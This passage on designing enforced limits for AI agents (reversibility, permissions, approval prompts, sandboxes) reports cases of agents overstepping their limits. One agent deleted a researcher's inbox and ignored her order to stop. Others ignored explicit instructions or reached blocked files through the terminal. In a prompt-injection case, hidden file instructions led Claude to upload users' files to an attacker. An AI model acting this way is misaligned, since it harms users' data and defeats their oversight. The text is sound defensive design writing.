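Irreversible actions seem to be rare enough to treat separately. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and often couldn't see the wider system. A developer could make most actions reversible and use prompts only for the rest. Fewer prompts alone would not be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining prompts would also need to show the action's consequence and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes, whether the user could recover from it.

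Limits that interfere with users' work can also lead them to remove those limits. Zhong and colleagues found that some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and the software then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. Repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

### An agent that deleted a researcher's email

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

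The agent did not get her confirmation first, so she had no chance to refuse. Her safeguard was a sentence in her instructions to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it. This is a common weakness. Zhong and colleagues counted 56 reports in which a model failed to follow explicit instructions. In 38 it ignored them, and in 28 the instructions had dropped out of the text available to the model when the software condensed a long session. (Some reports involved both.)

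An email permission that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have prevented the loss. The agent could have labeled the messages it proposed to remove, and the researcher could have deleted them herself. This built-in limit would have added a step for her, but the agent could not have emptied her inbox even if it lost track of an instruction.

An approval prompt that the email software enforced would have been the next best choice. She would probably have refused the first unexpected deletion. But if she had wanted the agent to delete thousands of old messages, the software would have had to show her either thousands of prompts, which she might have stopped reading, or one prompt covering more messages than she could have checked.

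A trash folder that kept messages for 30 days would have let her reverse the deletions, though it would not have prevented them. She also needed a way to stop the agent even if it ignored her instructions, such as a button that cuts off its access to the account.

A case from Anthropic's internal incident log also shows a mismatch between what a user requested and what an agent was permitted to do. The user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of code, and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the agent's login had not allowed it to delete anything on the server, that misunderstanding could not have caused damage there.

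### Verifying the limits

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet, so developers need to verify design-level controls too.

A limit can also work as specified and still fail. Cowork allowed network traffic only to approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's server. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the server's address was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own key.

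Other limits cover only one of several ways to get the same result. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools did not apply to commands it ran in the terminal. An agent that could not open a file with those tools could still open it from the terminal.

Limits like these are easier to test than a person's attention, which can fade with fatigue or change when the person knows about the test. A program can try to write outside the permitted folder, delete a protected file and contact a forbidden address, and can repeat every attempt after each update. But it checks only the routes that its developers thought of. Cowork's filter, for example, would have passed a test that tried only forbidden addresses.
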